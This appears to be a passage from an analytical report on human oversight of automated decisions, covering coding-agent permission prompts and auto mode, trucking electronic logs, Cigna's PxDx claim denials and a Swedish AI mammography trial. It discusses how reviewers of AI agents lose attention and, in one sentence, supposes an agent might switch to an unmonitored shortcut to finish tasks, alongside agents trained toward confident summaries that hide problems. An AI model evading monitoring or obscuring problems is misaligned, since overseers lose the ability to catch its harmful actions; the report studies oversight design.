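People may pay attention when they are directing work but stop paying attention when they are guarding against rare harm. Consistent with this, developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Many approved the agent's actions without much thought but reviewed the finished code closely. By stepping in and reviewing code, they were deciding what to do and what counted as done, which are also central parts of managerial control. If managers behave the same way, those who keep approvals for control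 may be good at noticing unwanted work but poor at noticing danger.

The simpler reading is that most commands are harmless, while many first plans are not quite what the user had in mind. Someone who checked both with equal care would still reject far more plans. Users also see only one plan per task, written in ordinary language, but dozens of commands in code. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small change. And users who switch to plan mode usually want to review a plan.

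The planted commands rule out one version of the simpler interpretation, in which people read every prompt carefully and find nothing wrong. But nobody planted anything in a plan. Researchers could distinguish between the two interpretations by adding a dangerous step to some plans and some prompts, and a harmless but unwanted step to others. If people pay attention mainly to the direction of the work, they should catch the unwanted step and miss the dangerous one in both places. If the number and readability of the requests matter more, people should catch both steps in the plan and miss both among the prompts.

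### What organizations did with the setting

When auto mode appeared in March, an administrator had to approve it before a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise accounts and for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. About six weeks later, on 28 September, Anthropic (2026) extended the auto mode default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider.

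Administrators can still set a different starting mode or remove auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start with manual approval by default. A count of the administrators who disabled auto mode would be useful evidence of motive, because they decide whether to allow it but don't have to answer the approval prompts themselves.

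Some companies made auto mode standard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of them, but it was written for Anthropic, which is unlikely to publicize customers who rejected the feature. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, which serves small businesses, wanted to remove repeated prompts without losing security. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had already begun building a similar tool. It approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, because the company thought it was too dangerous to skip permissions entirely.

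Staff at these companies still approve some actions by hand. One Gusto engineer checks each step when the agent works on live infrastructure, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The Nuro engineer reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health dislikes having the agent act on their behalf, so they set auto mode not to approve messages or emails to other people. The Gusto engineer's checks depend on how much harm a mistake could do, which fits a safety motive. The Garner manager's setting seems closer to a wish for control, though over the manager's own words, not employees.

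These companies dropped many individual approvals once an automatic check was available, which also fits a safety motive. But speed was a strong reason too. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic says auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more code changes, although the busiest programmers may have adopted it first.

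The change is weaker evidence that managers will give up control. Most of the people who stopped approving commands were the agents' users, and many had found the prompts a nuisance. In the earlier model, their private benefit from review was negative. Their managers lost little and may have gained authority. Under manual approval, an employee could write a personal rule that allowed almost any command, but auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Administrators can also forbid actions in every mode. By default, the automatic check stops the agent from merging a code change that no person has approved, so people still decide when the work is finished.

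### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to stay alert, follow what the agent is doing and know the task well enough to see that something is wrong. People who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it, so these abilities fade. Someone who learns the job with an agent may never acquire them. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

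Poor oversight could also make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make problems harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A user who reads plans carefully could still miss an action that departs from the plan.

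They propose six groups of remedies. Developers would build some into their products, and employers would have to provide the others.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the reviewer judges all of it together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors, and a reviewer who misses one gets a break or retraining |
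| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload limits | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the output |

Claude Code's permission prompts conflict with the last remedy, because the programmer who approves a command is usually waiting for its result. To monitor reviewers, an employer would need records of how long they spend on each decision and how often they disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the employer could also use these records to evaluate performance. A measure meant to improve safety could then increase managers' control over the reviewers.

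The position paper does not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and some of its evidence of lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Anthropic's study also doesn't settle whether supervising agents causes people to lose skill. Testers whose refusals fell from 17% to 5% within a session had probably lost concentration, since people are unlikely to forget in a few hours what a dangerous command looks like. A break might restore their concentration without the practice needed to recover a lost skill.

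Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but agents are changing quickly. They also take actions, while a search engine only returns results for the user to judge. Better explanations and logs would help, but users seldom read them closely, and the explanations can be wrong. Better-aligned agents might eventually need less oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that rules already in force require oversight.

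They also recommend automatic checks, but only for matters that don't need judgement. Anthropic's results suggest that such checks can also handle some matters that do, leaving fewer cases for people to review. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the check catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. It would block about five commands in every 1,000, roughly one of them dangerous. A person who saw only those five would have much more reason to read each one than a person who saw all 1,000.

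Nobody would review the dangerous commands that the check missed, so a company would need safeguards against them that don't rely on anyone's attention. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses were requests for limits on agents' powers, ways to observe their work or ways to undo their actions.

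## Electronic logs in American trucking

Some developers want better ways to observe their AI agents, and US law already requires this kind of monitoring for truck drivers. Since December 2017, nearly all long-distance trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Regulators introduced it to prevent crashes by tired drivers, but trucking companies (carriers) also use it to manage their staff. People who approve an AI agent's commands lose concentration, a problem the device doesn't have. It made drivers follow the rules on working hours more closely, but there is little evidence that it prevented crashes.

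### The hours limits and the paper logs

Federal hours-of-service rules allow up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day and set weekly limits. Time waiting at a warehouse counts toward the 14 hours but not the 11. A driver who starts at 6 a.m. and waits four hours for a load must stop driving by 8 p.m. and can drive for at most 10 hours.

For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Drivers had good reason to falsify them, because carriers pay nearly all long-distance drivers by the mile or the load, and usually pay nothing for waiting. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review by an expert committee, cites a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers. About three quarters admitted that they regularly broke the limits on their hours, and 19% said they had fallen asleep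 at the wheel in the previous month.

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that electronic logs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The rule took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. Drivers can still cheat, because the device automatically records only driving. A driver who spends three hours loading freight can log that time as off duty, so it doesn't count toward the weekly limit.

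### What employers added to the device

Levy's *Data Driven* draws on fieldwork at trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars to describe how carriers used the electronic logging devices that the law required them to buy. Manufacturers commonly sell the logging function as part of a larger fleet-management system, which can also show a dispatcher a truck's location, speed and fuel use, and how many legal hours its driver has left.

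In LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy compares the electronic log rule to a law that makes everyone carry a phone for calls. Almost every phone on sale also has a camera, internet access and GPS, so the law would in effect require a smartphone. Similarly, a carrier that already has to put a device in every cab can add tracking cheaply.

With few exceptions, the rule also extended monitoring to contractors who could otherwise have refused it. Many carriers hire these contractors, who own their trucks. According to the National Academies, they can resist technology that no regulation requires, whereas a carrier is free to install cameras in its employees' cabs.

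With a paper log, a sleepy driver could pull over for a nap and decide later how to record it, and a dispatcher knew little beyond what the driver chose to report. Levy argues that the new systems weaken this discretion. A dispatcher can now see that a truck has stopped while its driver still has legal hours, and ask why. The driver also loses working time by stopping, since the 14-hour period normally continues during a nap. A tired driver with hours left therefore has a reason to keep going, and even a rested driver has to stop once the hours run out. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy sums up the message drivers took from this as "We don't trust you to know the right thing to do".

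Labour process theorists would call this technical control, but an accurate log can also restrain managers. Some drivers had said they broke the hours rules to meet dispatchers' schedules, and an electronic record lets them prove that their hours have run out. GAO's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2016) notes that the final rule also included measures against harassment. A carrier may not use the device's data to push a driver to work while too tired or beyond the hours limits.

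Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logs years before the law required them, and manufacturers first marketed the devices as productivity tools. Those carriers evidently expected to benefit, perhaps through control over drivers, easier compliance, or fewer crashes.

### Hours violations, unsafe driving and crashes

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used eight large carriers that already had electronic logging devices as a comparison group for smaller carriers, most of which had waited for the mandate. The difference-in-differences analysis covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and 1 September 2018. If the mandate made roads safer, the smaller carriers should have improved relative to the large ones.

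Compliance with working-hours rules improved among independent owner-operators, who run one-truck businesses, after electronic logs became mandatory. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that inspectors found a deliberate violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of this group before the mandate, 8.0% during light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, a total fall of 43%. Large carriers had few violations to begin with, and their rate hardly changed.

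Unsafe driving violations, which include speeding and following too closely, rose most among the smallest carriers. Their crashes increased as well:

| Change in weekly average, 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

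These are simple comparisons of one year with the next. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports the published study's lower estimate of 26% for unsafe driving at one-truck carriers. Scott and colleagues conclude only that crash numbers at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers and may have risen.

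More freight or more small carriers could also have raised the counts. The researchers controlled for total freight spending, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and reached the same conclusion. But these are proxies for the miles each carrier drove, and owner-operators may have driven more in 2018 because freight rates were high.

Independent owner-operators have no manager, so their results show how drivers responded when the government monitored their hours and no employer used the same data to direct them. The study offers much less evidence on what happens when a dispatcher uses the device to keep an employee driving.

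### Why fewer violations need not mean fewer crashes

Suppose a driver used to drive for 12 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour, covering 720 miles, but logged only 11 hours. With an accurate log, the driver has to stop after 11 hours, which gives only 660 miles at the same speed. To earn as much as before, the driver would have to average about 65 miles an hour. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, a criminology term for switching to an offense that the authorities watch less closely after it becomes too hard to get away with another.

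Some drivers may also have had to speed to meet their schedules. The National Academies committee cites research by Beilock, from well before the mandate, on drivers who carried produce or drove refrigerated trucks out of Florida. Between 33% and 43% of them would have had to speed to arrive on time without breaking the hours rules.

Speeding may cause more crashes than fatigue. A federal study of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, associated driver fatigue with 13% of crashes and driving too fast for the conditions with 22.9%. If we treat these factors as separate causes, halving the crashes from fatigue would reduce the total by 6.5%, and a 28% increase in crashes from speeding would cancel that gain. The investigators also found that in 56% of crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles, the main failure was the other driver's, which a truck's log cannot prevent.

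Legal working hours are also a poor measure of tiredness. The device can show that a truck was parked all night, but not whether its driver slept. Blanco and colleagues monitored working drivers with cameras and sensors, and found that the risk of crashes, near-crashes and similar events differed little between the 8th and 11th hours of driving, but rose with total hours worked when drivers combined driving with several hours of other tasks. The record of those tasks depends on drivers reporting them honestly, and *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (2020) estimates that they take up about 27% of the average driver's working time. The driving limit may still be useful, since Jovanis and colleagues found that crash risk at three carriers tripled in the 11th hour of driving.

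### The official record and other explanations

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which enforces the mandate, reviewed it in *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023). The share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021, according to Land Line's *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023). The regulator reasoned that better compliance reduces the risk of crashes from fatigue. However, it could not determine the devices' effect on safety because the hours rules changed in 2020, the government granted exemptions during the pandemic, and a new national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations came into use, according to CCJ's *FMCSA mostly mum on ELDs safety effectiveness*.

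Even if the original forecast was right, the benefit would be hard to detect. Officials expected to prevent 26 deaths a year, about 0.5% of the 5,340 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2024. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, deaths fell by 8%, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved*. The lack of a visible fall in crashes is therefore weak evidence that the devices failed. The increase in unsafe driving among the carriers most affected is more worrying.

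In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, an industry analyst disputed that increase. He found that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry between the eight months before strict enforcement and the eight months after. He credited systems that let managers check a truck's speed, which carriers often adopt along with the log. The mandate already applied for more than three months of his "before" period, so his comparison could hide an early rise. But both findings could be true, since a one-truck business has no back office to check its speed. If he is right, the tracking that carriers added for their own purposes may have done more for safety than the log the government required.

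Large carriers have better safety records. The National Academies committee analyzed 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks and found that a carrier twice the size of another had 14% fewer unsafe driving violations, other observed factors being equal. Larger carriers also had fewer crashes, even though more of their drivers quit. The reason might be closer monitoring, better training or managers who care more about the firm's reputation, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

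Critics of the industry put more blame on paying drivers by the mile. Many drivers told Levy that the real problems were low pay and long waits at warehouses. The best-known evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, a large carrier that raised eligible drivers' pay by an average of 39% in the 1990s. Belzer and colleagues found that the higher pay was associated with about 50% fewer crashes. However, J.B. Hunt also changed its hiring policies, and the higher pay attracted more experienced drivers. The National Academies committee was not persuaded by the evidence that pay causes fatigue and crashes. Nearly all long-distance drivers are paid by the mile or the load, so researchers have almost nobody to compare them with.

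Pay by the mile existed long before the electronic log mandate, and large carriers use it too, so it can't by itself explain why unsafe driving rose at small carriers in 2018. More likely, mileage pay and the mandate caused the rise together. Mileage pay gave drivers a reason to cover the distance, and the logs removed one way of doing so. High freight rates may have strengthened the incentive that year.

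### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The logging mandate remains in force, but regulators have found serious problems with the devices. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that some carriers and device makers edit logs so that drivers can exceed the limits. In December 2025 FMCSA announced a stricter process for vetting devices, although it did not require independent certification. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency revoked 133 devices in November 2026, the most it had ever removed at once. Employers can evidently sometimes alter logs that drivers find hard to falsify, so a carrier could use the system to keep a driver moving and then hide the extra hours from inspectors.

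The federal logging rule still does not cover speed. FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) confirms that the government withdrew a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles because it considered trucks moving slower than other traffic a hazard. The government also kept the exemption from electronic logs for trucks made before 2000.

FMCSA plans two trials in 2027 that would give some drivers more choice about when to rest, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). Drivers could pause the 14-hour clock or split their sleeper-berth time more flexibly, so they could nap when tired without losing as much working time. If the trials also measure dangerous driving, they could show whether drivers use this discretion to rest or to fit in more miles.

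### Applying the case to AI oversight

A company that keeps people in the loop could make the same mistake as a regulator that counts hours violations. It can easily record how long a reviewer worked and whether they approved each of an AI agent's actions, but neither record shows how many harmful actions the reviewer caught. If the company also pays reviewers per case, a strict limit on their hours might lead them to check each case faster.

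The comparison is weaker for the AI agents themselves because, unlike truck drivers, they have no income to protect. An agent might still switch to an unmonitored shortcut if its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, but the trucking studies cannot show how likely that is.

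## Doctors checking machine output: insurance denials and breast screening

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, and in a Swedish breast screening study, software did the first sorting and a doctor had the final say. The doctors' reviews had little else in common. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many software-flagged claims they had cleared, while the Swedish researchers counted the cancers that radiologists missed after software had rated the scans.

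### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor who bills an insurer enters one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If it isn't, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

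In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, reported from internal documents and interviews with former employees that Cigna's medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed.

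Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small bills because checking them cost more than paying them. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process when both a nurse and a doctor reviewed it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Individual review could easily have cost more than that, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each one.

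If doctors had instead spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for the two months.

### Why a doctor had to sign

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Patients who later sued Cigna said its insurance policies also promised that a medical director would make these decisions. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it.

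The signature therefore supplied the formal authority to deny a claim and gave Cigna legal cover. This motive differs from wanting managerial control, which Cigna's executives had already exercised by approving the list of which diagnoses justified which procedures. They wanted the doctors who signed to do as little as possible, and Muney called manual review of every denial an "administrative hassle". If the law and the policies had let software deny claims alone, Cigna would probably have had no reason to involve doctors.

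Managers did gain control over the doctors. The list moved medical judgement from individual reviewers to the people who wrote the list, much as numerical control moved planning from machinists to programmers. The scorecards let managers compare the doctors' speed. But Cigna could have used the list without having doctors sign the denials, so this control doesn't explain why the company kept a human in the loop.

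### Cigna's defence

On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that it uses for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. A provider can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

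Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case. They say that medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Parts of this defence are reasonable. Cigna focused its doctors on denials, where a mistake could hurt a patient, and a doctor who knows the coverage policy may need only seconds to confirm that a code isn't on the list. But that doctor is checking the software's matching, not whether the patient needed the test. The 94% approval rate describes only the software. To judge the doctors' review, we would need to know how often they refused to sign a denial the software proposed, and neither Cigna nor ProPublica has published that number.

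The two sides also disagree about who benefits. Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and improved Cigna's profits. Cigna insures some customers itself and administers other plans for employers who pay the claims, so the savings could have gone to both Cigna and its clients.

### Errors that more time would not have caught

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

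ProPublica chose this case because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often PxDx was wrong. But it does show that a slower review can repeat an error when the reviewer applies the same questionable rule. A reviewer from outside Cigna corrected the mistake.

Cigna could have learned about its errors from appeals, but it expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Even if all 15,000 expected appeals were against wrongful denials, the other 15,000 would have gone unchallenged. Resubmitted claims might reveal some of these, although a new code on a claim doesn't show whether the original denial was a mistake.

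ProPublica later reported that customers of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mostly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure in advance. They won about 80% of these appeals. Advance authorization is separate from PxDx, and people are more likely to appeal a bad decision, so we can't infer PxDx's error rate from the 80% figure.

### Who takes the blame, and what an oversight rule can excuse

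Cigna might also have wanted its doctors to take the blame for decisions they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" and argues that blaming them protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes.

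Cigna's medical directors were partly in this position. Their names appeared on denial letters, and ProPublica named three of them along with the number of claims each had denied. However, most of the blame went to Cigna, which the patients sued. The doctors also had more freedom than a pilot in an emergency, since they could in principle have refused to sign. No published document shows that Cigna wanted them to take the blame, and the law already gave it enough reason to get their signatures.

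Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* fits PxDx better. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person who supposedly corrects it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

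Green was writing about governments, but Cigna's legal department seems to have accepted a similar justification. A doctor signed each denial, so the company could treat the system as lawful even though the doctor contributed very little.

An oversight rule can also help people challenge a flawed system. Cigna's patients have been able to sue over the lack of a real medical review partly because California law requires one. Without such a requirement, they would have had to show that their plans covered the treatments. A judge dismissed that part of their case because they had not identified the relevant plan terms. But by the time they sued in July 2023, Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade, and it took leaked documents to reveal how little the doctors did.

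### The lawsuits and state laws in 2026

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Drozd ruled that Cigna could not read its policies as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

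At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. Drozd also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six original plaintiffs. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

The court had not settled the main question by late August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its staff. The patients proposed to ask the court in late October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

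Some states have meanwhile made their rules more specific. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or another software tool deny care on medical grounds. This wording covers ordinary software, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each denial on medical grounds and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas has also restricted automated denials. Federal law generally prevents states from applying such rules to plans that employers fund themselves.

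California also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, but neither California nor Arizona requires them to measure how many wrongful denials their doctors catch. An insurer could make doctors open every file and still deny as many valid claims as before. Truck drivers, similarly, obeyed the limits on working hours more closely without having fewer crashes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

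Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two radiologists normally read each one, so that the second can catch cancers the first misses. Experienced breast radiologists are in short supply, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that this shortage makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The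 radiologists saw the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* reports that the radiologists, not the software, decided whether to call women back for more tests.

If the program gives one scan in ten the top score, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. Interim results from about 80,000 women showed a 44% reduction, a figure that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* repeats.

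*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the trial's scans were similar, about one in eight detectable cancers would have scored lower and depended on a single radiologist to notice it.

Gommers and colleagues followed the women for about two years, so they could count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. This count let them measure sensitivity, the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. False alarms were no more common with AI, since radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

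There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the result only just met their standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

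These figures also imply that the improvement in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have saved some women from dangerous disease later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into nearby tissue and are more often harmless, so a real benefit is more likely.

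A further round of screening would help answer this question. Radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) point out that the trial covered only one round. They also doubt that the results will apply directly to the United States, where a single radiologist typically reads each scan.

The trial tested the radiologists and the AI together. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so we can't tell how many more cancers the radiologists found or how many they overlooked because the AI gave a low score. But automation bias could not have inflated the results, because the researchers counted a missed cancer regardless of why the radiologist missed it.

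Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. Here an organization reduced human review after measuring how well a replacement performed, as we would expect if it kept the review for safety. But the shortage of radiologists also gave it a reason to reduce review, and the change did little to threaten anyone's authority because radiologists still decided whom to recall.

### Comparing the two designs

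| Feature | Cigna's PxDx | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average, according to ProPublica; Cigna disputes this | The 44% saving came from fewer readings, not faster ones |
| Information shown | Codes, coverage policy and basic claim details | The scan itself, a risk score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Independence | Cigna's own doctors saw the proposed denial | Radiologists saw the score; two read the highest-risk scans |
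| Power to refuse | Yes on paper, but nobody has published how often doctors used it | Yes, radiologists decided whether to recall each woman |
| Feedback on errors | Appeals, which Cigna expected from 5% of people | About two years of follow-up for cancers that screening missed |
| Detection rate | None published | 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI |

Cigna and the Swedish trial both used software to save doctors' time. Cigna cut the time a doctor spent on each denial to almost nothing, while the trial removed the second reading from lower-risk scans but still had one doctor examine each image properly.

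The information each doctor saw probably mattered as much as the time they had. A medical director given five more minutes with the same codes could have learned little more about the patient, whereas a radiologist could look at the scan and disagree with the software's score.

Neither design made the reviewers fully independent of the machine. Reviewers were more independent in an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading but did not reduce the number of initial readings. An organization may therefore have to choose between independent reviewers and a lighter workload.

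### Differences in task, stakes and incentives

This comparison shows that a review's design can make it useful or nearly useless. It doesn't show that Sweden's review worked because the motive was safety, or that Cigna's was superficial because the motive was legal cover. The stakes also differed, since a missed cancer can kill someone and a wrongful PxDx denial usually concerns a few hundred dollars. Mistakes are also easier to identify in screening, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed, while doctors can disagree indefinitely about whether a test was medically necessary.

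The Swedish results come from a randomized trial, while ProPublica relied on leaked documents and mostly anonymous former employees. Researchers were monitoring the Swedish radiologists' results, so an ordinary clinic might do worse with the same software.

Financial incentives could explain much of the contrast. If Cigna wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test, the patient or the provider bears the loss and the health plan keeps the $350. Unless someone appeals, catching the error would only reduce the plan's savings. A missed breast cancer can leave the Swedish health service with a sicker patient and more expensive treatment, so even a manager who cared only about money would have more reason to catch that kind of error.

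A safety motive does not guarantee a good design either. Coding agents' permission prompts exist largely to prevent harm, but testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

An insurer could separate the effect of design from these other differences by randomly assigning flagged claims to batch signing, individual review of the codes, or individual review of the patient's file. It could include some denials that outside doctors had judged wrong and count how many its medical directors caught under each arrangement. The managers' response would also be evidence of their motive. If the directors caught almost none of these errors when signing in batches and the company kept batch signing anyway, it would be hard to argue that it had them review claims to protect patients.
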